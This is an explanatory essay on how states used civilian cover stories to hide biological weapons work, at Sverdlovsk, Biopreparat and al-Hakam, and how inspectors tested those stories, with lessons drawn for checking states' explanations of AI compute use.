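# Civilian cover stories for weapons programs, from Sverdlovsk to al-Hakam, and what they imply for checking AI compute explanations

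## Why the stated purpose of a dual-use activity matters

A civilian cover story is a false but innocent-sounding explanation for a place or activity that serves a weapons program. Three of the best-documented examples concern biological weapons. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. It also ran much of its weapons research through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that sold medicines and veterinary products. Iraq told United Nations inspectors in the 1990s that a plant called al-Hakam made animal feed. Any future agreement on artificial intelligence would raise a similar problem, because a state would have to explain what it had used its AI chips for.

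Dual-use equipment is hard to check because it can serve both a permitted and a forbidden purpose. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, points out that the fermenters in drug factories, dairies and distilleries could also produce biological agents. Satellite images reveal little about such buildings, and she adds that telling peaceful from military work is barely easier from inside. By October 1995 UN inspectors were monitoring 79 Iraqi sites for biological work, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Thirteen were breweries, distilleries and dairies, and 35 were research and university sites. As far as the inspectors then knew, only five of the 79 had played a significant part in the weapons program.

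AI chips are dual-use in much the same way. One week a rack of chips can train a model that an agreement forbids, and the next it can run a chatbot for office workers. Someone looking in from the corridor would see no difference.

A government cannot ban fermenters without closing breweries, so rules on dual-use equipment have to depend on its purpose. The party under suspicion knows that purpose best. A purpose claim is that party's statement, true or false, of what a facility, material or activity is for.

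### A ban that depends on justification

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It has 189 states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Under Article I, they agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". A second clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, whatever the justification.

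Lawyers call the first clause a general purpose criterion because whether a stock is legal depends on its purpose, not on a list of forbidden microbes or a limit in kilograms. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a stock far larger than any vaccine work could need would breach the treaty. One advantage of this wording is that it also covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972. But a state with a suspicious stock can always offer a justification, and the dispute is then about whether anyone should believe it. The word "protective" makes such justifications especially easy to offer. Until July 1995, Iraq maintained that it had run only a small defensive research program with ten staff.

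The BWC has no inspectorate to test such answers. Article V provides for consultation between states, and Article VI lets a state ask the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, to investigate a suspected breach. Years of talks on a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty stopped in 2001. In 2022 the parties set up a working group that has taken up verification again. Its last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on most of the draft text, formally or informally, by the end of August. However, much of the verification passage concerns what further talks should cover, and delegates still disagreed about whether any arrangements could be legally binding. The same reports credit the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from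 becoming widespread, even without inspectors.

### Iraq's duty to explain

Iraq faced very different terms. It had signed the BWC but had not ratified it when a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in early 1991. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the conditions of the ceasefire, gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its stocks of agents, and its research, development and manufacturing facilities. Iraq also had to accept urgent on-site inspections by a special commission, UNSCOM, which would inspect the declared sites and could choose others. The ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, would stay in force until the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this.

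In August 1991 the UN Security Council condemned Iraq's violations in *Resolution 707* and demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of its programs. The phrase became the name for this type of declaration, which Iraq rewrote several times. Iraq submitted one version of its biological disclosure on 4 August 1995 and thirteen days later told the inspectors to disregard it.

Iraq had to supply the account for UNSCOM to check. According to *Iraq*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, most verification regimes begin by assuming that a state complies, but UNSCOM took a new approach. The Council created UNMOVIC to replace it in 1999. In November 2002 UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, said the inspectors would assume that Iraq had forbidden weapons unless it could prove otherwise, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iraq Bears Burden of Proof*. "The production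 of mustard gas is not exactly the same as production of marmalade," he said, and one could expect the makers to have kept track of it. In remarks carried by RFE/RL, he argued that Iraq, unlike the inspectors, had the budgets, the archives and the reports of individuals.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the side that holds the records, but doing so assumes that records exist. In 1991 Iraq destroyed many weapons on its own, in breach of resolution 687. In a November 1997 letter to the Security Council, quoted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it said it had kept no written or visual record of the destruction because it had not foreseen having to prove anything. That may have been an excuse, but a state that really has got rid of its weapons and kept no records cannot meet Blix's demand.

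### What a justification has to account for

In practice a purpose claim has to account for something that outsiders can see or count. At Sverdlovsk this was a disease. Anthrax is a bacterial infection of animals and people, and its form depends on how the bacteria enter the body. CDC's *Clinical Overview of Anthrax*, a guide from the US public health agency, describes three main forms, along with two rare ones:

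- Skin anthrax, the most common, comes from handling infected animals or products such as wool and hides. Without treatment it kills up to a fifth of patients.
- Gut anthrax comes from raw or undercooked meat of an infected animal. More than half of untreated patients die.
- Lung anthrax comes from breathing in the bacteria's spores, and it starts mainly in the lymph nodes of the chest. It is almost always fatal without treatment. Symptoms usually begin within a week but can take up to two months.

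The route of infection therefore bears directly on an explanation that blames meat.

At al-Hakam, Iraq had to explain a factory and its supplies. It said the factory was built to make single-cell protein, which is dried yeast or bacteria for feeding animals. Hospitals use small amounts of growth medium, the nutrient on which bacteria are grown, to diagnose infections, while producers use it in bulk. All of Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, according to Iraq's own figures in an UNSCOM report published by the United Nations in April 1995. Inspectors test claims about supplies with a material balance. They compare what a state acquired with what it used, destroyed or still has, and any remainder needs explaining.

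For AI, the relevant quantity is compute, the work that chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training builds or changes a model, and inference runs a finished one to answer requests. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, and the share of it that a job achieves is its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so a thousand of them do about 10²⁴ in a month. Inspectors could not tell from that total alone whether the chips were training or doing inference. If an agreement limited training but not inference, a state over the limit would have a reason to call its training inference. Inspectors might then ask for logs and try to re-run a sample of the logged computation on trusted machines to see whether it gives the logged result.

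### Cover stories, secrecy and honest error

A purpose claim becomes a cover story when it is false and the state maintains it with documents, staff, products or real civilian activity. Biopreparat, for example, traded in veterinary products, which Smithson describes as masking the military purpose of many of its facilities. Plain secrecy offers no explanation of the activity, as when Soviet weapons scientists worked in closed cities that did not appear on maps. Secrecy by itself is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because armies and drug companies also guard lawful work. A cover story gives inspectors more to check, because it includes claims about customers, deliveries and building plans.

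Some cover stories contain a good deal of truth. A factory may make animal feed today even though it was built for something else. In April 1995, UNSCOM was worried about the original purpose of al-Hakam rather than its current use.

Honest error is harder to distinguish from deception. Before Iraq's declaration of December 2002, Blix told the Council that Iraqi officials were unsure how to account for dual-use materials in petrochemical factories, medical laboratories and farming. There were hundreds of such sites, perhaps thousands, and any inventory of that size will contain mistakes. The direction of the mistakes may reveal a false account, since some careless errors should make the state look worse than it is. When UNSCOM's experts read a draft Iraqi disclosure in July 1995, they found that its omissions "followed a pattern" and appeared designed to hide any evidence of filled weapons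 or of links with the military. A state can also claim error as part of its cover story, as Iraq did when it called a vast purchase of growth medium, supposedly for hospitals, a one-off mistake.

### Weighing evidence with a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the finding if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the finding favors neither explanation.

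In a hypothetical case, inspectors think there is one chance in ten that a feed factory is really a weapons plant, which gives odds of 1 to 9. They go in and find fermenters. Both kinds of plant would certainly have them, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. The inspectors would learn nothing more about the building's purpose by photographing every fermenter in it.

They then ask which farmers buy the feed, and the managers cannot name any. Suppose this would happen at 5% of real feed factories and 60% of disguised ones. The ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12, so the odds of a weapons plant become 12 to 9, a probability of about 57%. That is a strong reason to keep looking but well short of proof. If the managers had named real customers, the ratio would have been 40 to 95, and the probability of a weapons plant would have dropped to between 4 and 5%.

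Those percentages depend on how much effort the other side puts into its cover story. A weapons plant that sells some feed will have real customers too, so evidence of customers loses most of its value. The documents and products of a cover story are meant to bring the ratio between the percentages closer to 1. Inspectors can't simply multiply the ratios for different pieces of evidence unless the pieces are independent. Ten invoices from one office count for little more than one if the same clerk could have forged them all. A ratio also compares only the explanations that somebody has thought of, and may leave out others, such as a badly run feed factory that has no customers either.

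The quantity of a material can often distinguish a civilian purpose from a weapons purpose when the equipment cannot. A small amount of growth medium fits a hospital and a weapons program equally well, but many tonnes of it do not. This is one reason the words "in quantities" in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention matter so much.

The burden of explanation determines what happens when these ratios stay close to 1, but it doesn't change the ratios themselves. Under the BWC, an accused state was left alone if doubts remained unresolved, whereas under resolution 687 Iraq stayed under sanctions. In April 1995 UNSCOM went further and treated the lack of an explanation as evidence. It concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq's purchases were for weapons, because Iraq had failed to account for them by legitimate uses. That inference depends on the assumption that an innocent buyer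 could have accounted for the purchases.

### The three cases

The years below run from the start of each claim to the government's own admission. Outsiders had doubts earlier, and a high-level defector left Biopreparat in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet weapons program in 1992, but high-level officials under Vladimir Putin have since called it purely defensive, as Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

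| Case | The claim | Years it held | What chiefly broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk deaths | People caught anthrax from contaminated meat | 1979–1992 | Autopsies that showed lung anthrax; victims' addresses downwind of a military site |
| Biopreparat | A civilian organisation for medicines and veterinary products | 1973–1992 | Testimony from its own scientists |
| al-Hakam | A plant for single-cell protein | 1991–1995 | Missing growth medium; a design and paperwork that did not fit a feed plant |

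## How the Soviet Union explained the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

On 4 April 1979 five people with a sudden, severe illness entered hospital in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow. Doctors thought the first two patients had blocked intestines. When surgery showed otherwise, they called Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious-disease specialist in Moscow, who made a provisional diagnosis of anthrax on 7 April. Laboratory tests confirmed it a few days later. Admissions peaked on 10 April, with ten patients, and the last patient arrived in mid-May. The Soviet physicians gave this account to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who recorded it in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986).

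*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the city responded. From 12 April, ambulances took most suspected cases to City Hospital No. 40. Medical teams visited patients' homes, handed out antibiotics and took samples of meat. Clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 people, and about 80% of them had at least one dose. In the district where most patients lived, fire brigades washed buildings and trees, and work crews asphalted several dirt streets. Washing trees seems an odd response to contaminated meat, though frightened officials may have tried everything they could think of.

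### The first reports and the Soviet reply

The story reached the West through émigrés. In October 1979, *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt, printed a short unsigned report of a germ accident that had killed thousands, but it placed the accident in Novosibirsk rather than Sverdlovsk. *Possev* published a fuller version in January 1980. It claimed that an explosion at a military site in Sverdlovsk had released a cloud of bacteria in April 1979, that 30 to 40 new patients had arrived each day for a month, and that about a thousand people had died. *Bild Zeitung*, a West German tabloid, published a similar account in February.

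In mid-March the US embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry for an explanation. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) recounts that leaks from the White House set off accusations of treaty-breaking around the world before the ministry answered. The ministry replied within days that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock in March and April 1979, and that people had caught the intestinal form from meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. On 24 March the state news agency Tass followed with an article called "A Germ of Lying", which accused Washington of stirring up the arms race.

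### The parts of the account

Part of the Soviet explanation was true, and foreigners could read some of it in print. Anthrax was common around Sverdlovsk. The Soviet physicians counted 156 animal outbreaks from 1949 to 1978 at 32 places in the region, and a Soviet publication of 1974 had already listed 35 outbreaks from 1956 to 1968. Sheep and cattle south of the city died of the disease in April 1979. In one village 50 km away, a local commission recorded that seven sheep and a cow had died.

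Soviet officials traced the contaminated meat to animal feed. In their account, fodder was short after the wet summer of 1978, so the authorities let private owners buy a feed supplement made of slaughterhouse waste and grain. A meat plant at Aramil, just outside the city, failed to sterilise one 29-ton lot, which went on sale on 25 March. The first animal fell ill four days later. Owners then slaughtered sick animals without calling a vet and sold the meat privately. The physicians acknowledged that nobody at the plant had kept records of sterilisation times and that workers moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. These admissions made them sound candid, but sloppiness at a feed plant was far less damaging to admit than a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

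The authorities' actions in 1979 also supported the story. Police at highway checkpoints seized uninspected meat coming from the south, and officials burned it. Newspapers and posters warned people about uninspected meat and sick animals. One leaflet, dated 18 April 1979 and printed in 20,000 copies, told residents not to buy meat from private sellers. It mentioned that anthrax has a lung form but explained only how people catch the skin and gut forms. The leaflet looked like strong evidence because it was printed months before any foreigner asked about the outbreak. But a district health office would have printed it whether the meat story was true or the staff merely believed what their superiors told them.

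Three articles followed in Soviet journals in 1980. Nikiforov and the epidemiologist Ivan Bezdenezhnykh reported in a medical journal that meat from two affected households contained anthrax bacteria. They did not say how many people had fallen ill or mention any deaths. A legal magazine described the prosecution of two people who had sold meat from sick animals, and a veterinary journal covered the livestock outbreak.

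The KGB, the Soviet security service, protected the official account by confiscating hospital and public health records, as local medical officials later told Meselson and colleagues. NWA Online's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* reports that it also ordered doctors to keep silent. Without the records, a local doctor who doubted the official diagnosis had little evidence to show a visitor. The seizure is weaker evidence of a weapons accident than it may seem, because the Soviet state also hid ordinary epidemics. A 1988 cable to Washington from U.S. Embassy Moscow, *Discussions on 1979 Sverdlovsk "Anthrax" Incident and Current Status of Chemical Weapons*, cites a 1980 typhus outbreak in Uzbekistan that killed at least 30 people and that the health ministry never reported.

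| Claim | What the Soviet side offered | What an outsider could check by 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock in the region often had anthrax | Published counts of outbreaks | The counts, which were broadly true |
| Bad feed from Aramil infected the animals | Physicians' statements about one 29-ton lot | Nothing at the plant |
| People bought infected meat | Posters, a leaflet, journal articles, reports of laboratory tests | The printed matter, but no samples |
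| 79 patients had gut anthrax | Talks and autopsy photographs | The photographs that the speakers chose |
| 64 people died | Case counts and a mention of burial records | Nothing without a visit to the city |

### What American intelligence had

In October 1979 the CIA had an émigré's report of 40 to 60 deaths, but judged that there was too little evidence to blame illegal storage of a weapons agent. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from spring 1979. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, the analysts found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, and of a visit by the Soviet defense minister. By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, also had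 reports that many of the victims worked at a nearby ceramics factory. A CIA memorandum from about that time called the evidence for a weapons agent circumstantial but "compelling".

The main difficulty was that patients had kept arriving for some six weeks, while specialists then believed that people who breathed in anthrax spores fell ill within about a week. The analysts proposed that a cloud had caused the first deaths and that meat from cattle infected by the cloud had caused the later ones. The American explanation therefore also relied on contaminated meat, and it was more complicated than the Soviet one. The specialists were wrong about the timing, since lung anthrax can take up to two months to appear.

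A 1981 US Army report put the release at tens of kilograms of spores. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), written for the public, gave a lower figure of up to 10 kg but repeated reports of hundreds of deaths within ten days and 1,000 or more cases. It also described total military control within two weeks and aircraft spraying disinfectant on roofs. The agency was right that the spores had come through the air from the military site, but its casualty figures were far too high, and the Soviet count of 64 deaths was much closer to the truth. Fieldwork in the 1990s also found that soldiers had played little part in the medical response.

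### The talks in Moscow and the 1988 visit

The CIA consulted Meselson early in 1980. He concluded that someone had to go to Sverdlovsk, and he spent years asking for permission. A trip seemed likely in 1983 until Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence* lists another refusal in May 1986. That August, the Soviet government invited him to talk with four physicians who had worked on the outbreak, including Nikiforov, Bezdenezhnykh and Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister who had directed the response.

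Over three days, mostly at a Moscow hospital, they answered Meselson's questions in detail. They gave him original posters, a list of foreigners who had been in Sverdlovsk and an official report dated 25 May 1979. Nikiforov projected 14 color autopsy photographs showing bleeding in the intestines, and said that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged in every case. Soviet laboratories had judged the bacteria in the feed, the meat and the patients to be the same strain. In his memo, Meselson put his doubts in brackets, writing "how?" beside the estimate that hundreds or even thousands of people had eaten infected meat.

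Back in Washington, Meselson told officials that the Soviets had not yet given a satisfactory explanation, although their story "seemed to hang together". The State Department complained that he had not pressed the Soviets with "tough questions". When he returned to Moscow in January 1988, he asked to see the military site. A Soviet colonel answered that any such visit would have to be reciprocal. According to the U.S. Embassy Moscow cable, Meselson called the meat explanation completely plausible but added that whether it was completely truthful was another question.

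Burgasov, Nikiforov and a third physician, V. P. Sergiev, came to the United States that April and spoke to more than 200 medical scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with all 64 deaths among the intestinal cases. When someone asked Burgasov what the military site in Sverdlovsk was for, he referred the question to the Defense Ministry.

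Meselson and colleagues later wrote that those of them who attended the meetings found the visitors' case plausible but thought it needed more evidence from epidemiology and autopsies. The CIA was not persuaded, and in a May 1988 paper subtitled "The Deception Continues" it attacked the Soviet explanation that most victims were men because the head of the household got the most meat and because drinking had damaged men's stomachs.

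### Why the account persuaded able scientists

Like Meselson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg found the Soviet account credible. He judged it "very likely to be true" in an October 1986 memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance with the BW Disarmament*. He had just been to Moscow with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. He thought the émigrés' testimony was mostly hearsay from people who could not tell one form of anthrax from another.

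The press reports were weak evidence because they repeated a single magazine, *Possev*, which had first named the wrong city. The biochemist Zhores Medvedev traced them to it in a *New Scientist* article, which Martin Kaplan (1980) of the Pugwash Conferences, a forum for scientists from East and West, sent to Soviet diplomats. The US government had better evidence, but it was secret, so outside scientists could not assess it. Meselson knew of an American physicist who had worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979 and noticed nothing. This was evidence against a thousand deaths, but hardly against 64 in a city of more than a million.

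The Soviet account also had precedents. In 1927, infected sausage in Yaroslavl reportedly gave 27 people intestinal anthrax, killing all of them. In 1952, a bad batch of bone meal infected hundreds of pigs in Ohio and neighboring states. Meat could also explain why cases appeared over a long period, because people keep it in refrigerators, whereas a cloud passes quickly. In the Statecraft interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson recalls finding that four of the villages with sick animals lay in a straight line. He supposed at the time that they lay along a highway.

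These arguments were reasonable, but agreement with the medical literature was a weak test. Burgasov and Nikiforov knew that literature as well as their guests did, and any false account they helped to prepare would have agreed with it. They had also chosen almost everything that the Americans could examine. Suppose that only half of the 64 victims had the intestinal damage in Nikiforov's photographs. If 14 victims were drawn at random, the chance that all of them had the damage would be about one in 100,000, but a speaker free to choose among the autopsies could always pick 14 that showed it. The pictures therefore showed that some victims had damaged intestines, but they were almost no evidence of how many.

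Even so, some figures did not fit the story well. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, about 95% of Soviet anthrax cases were normally of the skin and 2.4% intestinal, while at Sverdlovsk the intestinal share was supposedly 82%. An outbreak that began with people butchering sick animals should have produced more skin sores, though at Yaroslavl sausage spread the disease without causing them.

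The physicians also told Meselson that no two patients came from the same household. As a rough illustration, suppose 2,000 people in households of three ate the meat at equal risk. Then 79 cases should include about three pairs from the same household, and the chance of no pairs would be only about one in twenty. In 1988 the visitors partly explained this by saying that families saved scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work. The Americans did not have a list of patients with addresses, workplaces and dates of illness, which would have been much harder to explain away.

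### Caution and its critics

Meselson had good grounds for caution. Washington was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty but would not publish its evidence, some of which was wrong. During the same years, he was showing that Washington's "yellow rain" charge was unsound. The plan he agreed with the visiting physicians in 1988 rightly included a review of the tissue evidence, interviews with survivors and a full compilation of case data. Lederberg kept the epidemic separate from the weapons question, and wanted Washington to stop citing the deaths as proof but keep pressing Moscow about its secret military laboratories.

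In print, though, Meselson was less cautious. His 1988 article called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks". It said the American version needed objective review and that continued Soviet openness could remove any reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural. According to Wampler and Blanton, he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, quoted his 1988 judgment and called the Soviet assurances "a cunning web of falsehoods", but credited him with reversing himself. In the Statecraft interview, Meselson says he had only reported what the Russians told him and held no strong belief either way. His remarks from January 1988, recorded in a cable, support that, but the article reads as more favorable to Moscow than he remembers.

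Some of the Soviet physicians may have believed what they said. Olga Yampolskaya, who treated patients in 1979 and interpreted at the 1986 talks, later co-wrote the study that refuted the meat explanation. Meselson suspects that the lie began at Compound 19, whose commander had reason to hide the accident from his superiors. If so, questioning the doctors more sharply might have revealed little, because the people who knew the cause were elsewhere. Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk through 1989 and arrived in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

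## How autopsies, addresses and wind records refuted the meat explanation

The KGB confiscated the hospital records but missed some of the autopsy evidence. Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, two Sverdlovsk pathologists who had taken part in the autopsies, still had notes and preserved tissue from 42 victims when Meselson's team arrived in June 1992. Abramova and Grinberg re-examined the tissue with two members of the team, the Texas pathologist David Walker and Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated patients in 1979. The four published their results in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, as *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993).

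### What the autopsies showed

Lymph nodes filter fluid from the tissue around them, so the worst-damaged nodes tend to show where bacteria entered the body. Inhaled spores travel to nodes in the chest, while bacteria from infected meat reach nodes in the abdomen. All 42 victims had bleeding, dying nodes in the chest, and only nine had inflamed nodes in the abdomen. In 11 victims the pathologists also found a patch of pneumonia where the bacteria had apparently entered the lung.

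The gut had also bled in 39 of the 42 victims. Abramova and colleagues attributed this to bacteria spreading through the blood, which had also carried them to the membranes around the brain in 21 victims. The photographs of damaged intestines that Nikiforov showed in Moscow may therefore have been genuine, and he would hardly have needed to select the cases. In a random draw of 14 of these 42 victims, all 14 would have had gut damage about 29% of the time.

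Nikiforov's choice of organs mattered. U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Visit of Matthew Meselson to Study the Causes and Characteristics* (1992) reports that a pathologist in Meselson's team told American diplomats that the pictures available before 1992 had shown damage to the intestines but none to the chest. Even Nikiforov's remark that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged could have been true of most victims, because the worst damage was in the nodes between the lungs.

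The autopsy evidence has one gap. In *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, Meselson (1993) passed on his colleagues' warning that nobody had studied the pathology of confirmed intestinal anthrax in the same way. Without such a study, it is hard to estimate how often infected meat would damage the chest nodes. For the meat explanation to work, infected meat would have to damage them nearly every time while sparing the abdominal nodes in 33 out of 42 victims, which seems very unlikely.

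*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a 2026 review, points out that natural anthrax almost always affects the skin. A large group of lung cases is therefore suspicious in itself. But the autopsies could not show where the spores had come from, and natural epidemics of lung anthrax had occurred in Russian villages early in the 20th century. To find the source, the team needed to know where the victims had been.

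### Rebuilding the list of victims

The Russian authorities were reluctant to help. Aleksei Yablokov, Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health, at first told Meselson that there was no point in disturbing skeletons in the closet, though he later wrote letters of introduction. The team's warm welcome in the city soon cooled. Officials canceled meetings and barred the visitors from a district to the south where animals were rumored to have died in 1979. No veterinarian or military officer would see them. By the end of that first trip they had spoken to 25 families, but the map they showed at the embassy had only 12 addresses. They went back in August 1993.

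The team's most useful document was a list of 68 people who had died, with their birth years and home addresses. Officials had compiled it from KGB records, and the Russian government used it to compensate the families under an April 1992 law. The team got the list from L. P. Mishustina, a member of parliament from Sverdlovsk. In *A Deputy's Request*, she had already urged Yeltsin to open an official investigation and complained that each family had received only 50 rubles.

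Meselson and colleagues checked the list against sources the KGB had not compiled. In the part of a city cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, they found 61 grave markers with names from the list and five that were illegible or missing their name plates. Of the 42 people in the autopsy notes, 41 were on the list, and the other was an unidentified man. Hospital records listed about 110 people whom doctors had apparently screened for anthrax. Of these, 48 had died, and 46 of the dead were on the list.

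If the official list missed people at random, these overlaps imply a total of about 70 deaths. That estimate would be too low if all the sources missed the same people, such as soldiers who died inside a closed military site. In *Correcting The Congressional Testimony of Dr. David Morens*, Leitenberg gives an official toll of 66 but thinks the true number may be about 100.

The list did not include workplaces, so the team went to people's homes to ask. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families. Meselson waited in the car while his female colleagues knocked on doors. "Everybody gave them tea and cake," he said in *Matthew Meselson*, a profile in The Scientist. Most of the death certificates families showed them gave the cause as sepsis, or blood poisoning, and did not mention anthrax.

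The interviewers mainly wanted to know where people had worked and on which shift. Many residents already blamed and hated the military, which could have biased their memories, but a grudge against the army would not have changed those answers much.

The team dropped three people from the list because a re-examination of preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. It added the unidentified man and 11 survivors, for a total of 77 patients.

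### The strip, the villages and the wind

The team knew where 66 of these patients, including some survivors, lived and worked. Most lived and worked in the south of the city. Nine did neither, which seemed to conflict with the idea that the spores had come from one place. But relatives explained that five of the nine had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base just south of Compound 19. The classes began at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 2 April, a date one family confirmed from a diary, and the men went home every evening.

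The five reservists may be the most informative patients in the study. They had no obvious reason to buy meat from the same butcher as people in the southern district. If they caught anthrax at the base, it was during the daytime and no earlier than 2 April.

The team therefore mapped where the patients had probably been during the day that week. It placed most workers at their workplaces, but placed reservists and anyone who lived or worked in a military compound at the compound. It placed night workers, pensioners, vacationers and the unemployed at home. On this map, 57 of the 66 patients were in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km south-southeast from Compound 19 to the city limit.

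Three of the other nine lived inside the strip, so the team plotted them at their homes instead, bringing the total to 60. Changing locations after seeing the map makes the result look a little stronger than it is, but even without the change, 57 of the 66 people, or 86%, were in the strip. Of the last six, a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker had jobs that could have taken them into the strip, and a fourth was working temporarily in the southern district.

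Eighteen of the patients worked at a ceramics factory near the southern end. Ten of them worked in one large, unpartitioned building where about 450 people made pipes.

Soviet publications and veterinary documents listed six villages where livestock had died of anthrax that April. Some of the documents came from Burgasov, who had defended the meat explanation in Moscow and Washington. All six villages lay on a line extending the strip into the countryside, the farthest being Abramovo, 50 km from Compound 19.

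The first two sheep at Abramovo died on 5 April, three days after the reservists' first class. Seven sheep died in all, each belonging to a different owner. Local officials treated or vaccinated 298 sheep in the village, so about 2% of the flock died.

Weather records supplied the date, Monday 2 April. The airport east of the city had recorded the wind every three hours, and an archive in Colorado held the readings. Between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the line only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. Fewer than 2% of readings from the rest of April showed that direction. These records are unusually trustworthy because airport staff made them before there was anything to dispute, and a copy was outside Soviet control.

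A single day of infection also explained the late cases, which American analysts in 1980 had attributed to a second wave of victims infected by meat. If everyone inhaled spores on 2 April, the most common delay before illness among those who died was nine to ten days, and the longest was 43. Earlier estimates of two to six days came from very few human cases. Experiments on monkeys, published between 1956 and 1966, had already found that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks and cause disease up to about 90 days after exposure.

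### Meat sold in the neighborhood

Meat sold throughout the city cannot explain this map. If 5% of the city, or 60,000 people, spent their days in the strip, which is probably an overestimate, about three of the 66 patients should have been there, but the team found 60.

A defender of the Soviet account could reply that one private seller worked in the southern district, perhaps near the factory gates. This explanation is much better because it accounts for the clustering at homes and workplaces. It also fits the livestock disease in the countryside to the south, where the seller might have bought his animals.

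| Finding | Infected meat sold in the southern district | Spores carried on the wind from Compound 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Most patients were in one part of the city | Fits | Fits |
| People fell ill over six weeks | Fits, if families stored the meat | Fits, since spores can survive in the lungs |
| Damaged chest nodes in all 42 autopsies | Very hard to explain | Expected |
| Five reservists from other parts of the city | Fits only if the meat reached them too | Expected |
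| Six villages on the line of the strip | A coincidence of where farmers bought feed | Expected |
| Wind along that line on 2 April | A coincidence | Required |
| No patient under 24 | Unexplained | Unexplained |

Soviet officials had blamed private sales of uninspected meat, an unlikely source for an army kitchen, though the reservists could still have eaten infected meat at the base. Evidence from Abramovo also counts against the meat explanation. People there lived alongside the sick animals and had to slaughter some of them, yet the owners whom the team interviewed said that nobody in the village had caught anthrax. If people were catching the disease from animals, the animal cases should have come first, but the first patient in the city fell ill on 4 April, a day before the first animal death with a documented diagnosis.

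A rough calculation shows how strong the evidence is even after large concessions to the theory that a local seller's meat caused the outbreak. The first concession is that he sold it exactly where the patients were, so the addresses fit both explanations equally well and have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Suppose bad feed was equally likely to have gone in any direction across the southern half of the compass, and that the line is 20 degrees wide. One delivery route might have served all six villages, so together they count as a single coincidence with a chance of 20 in 180, or 11%. If a cloud had a 90% chance of producing the same pattern, the pattern is about 8 times as likely under a cloud as under bad feed.

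We assume a 2% chance that the wind blew along the line on any one day by coincidence. A match on 2, 3 or 4 April would have impressed the investigators, so the chance of a coincidence over all three days is 6%. The chance of a match if there was a cloud is 90%, which is 15 times as high.

The direction of a delivery road does not affect the wind, so it is reasonable to multiply these two ratios, which gives about 120. Someone who thought in 1988 that meat was nine times as likely as a cloud should now put the odds at about 13 to 1 in favor of the cloud, a probability of 93%. The percentages are guesses, but most of them favor the meat explanation.

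This leaves out the reservists and the autopsies, and it gives no weight to the addresses. The addresses should count against the meat explanation, but less than 66 independent cases would, because people who work in the same pipe shop may also buy their lunch from the same vendor.

### Objections to the study

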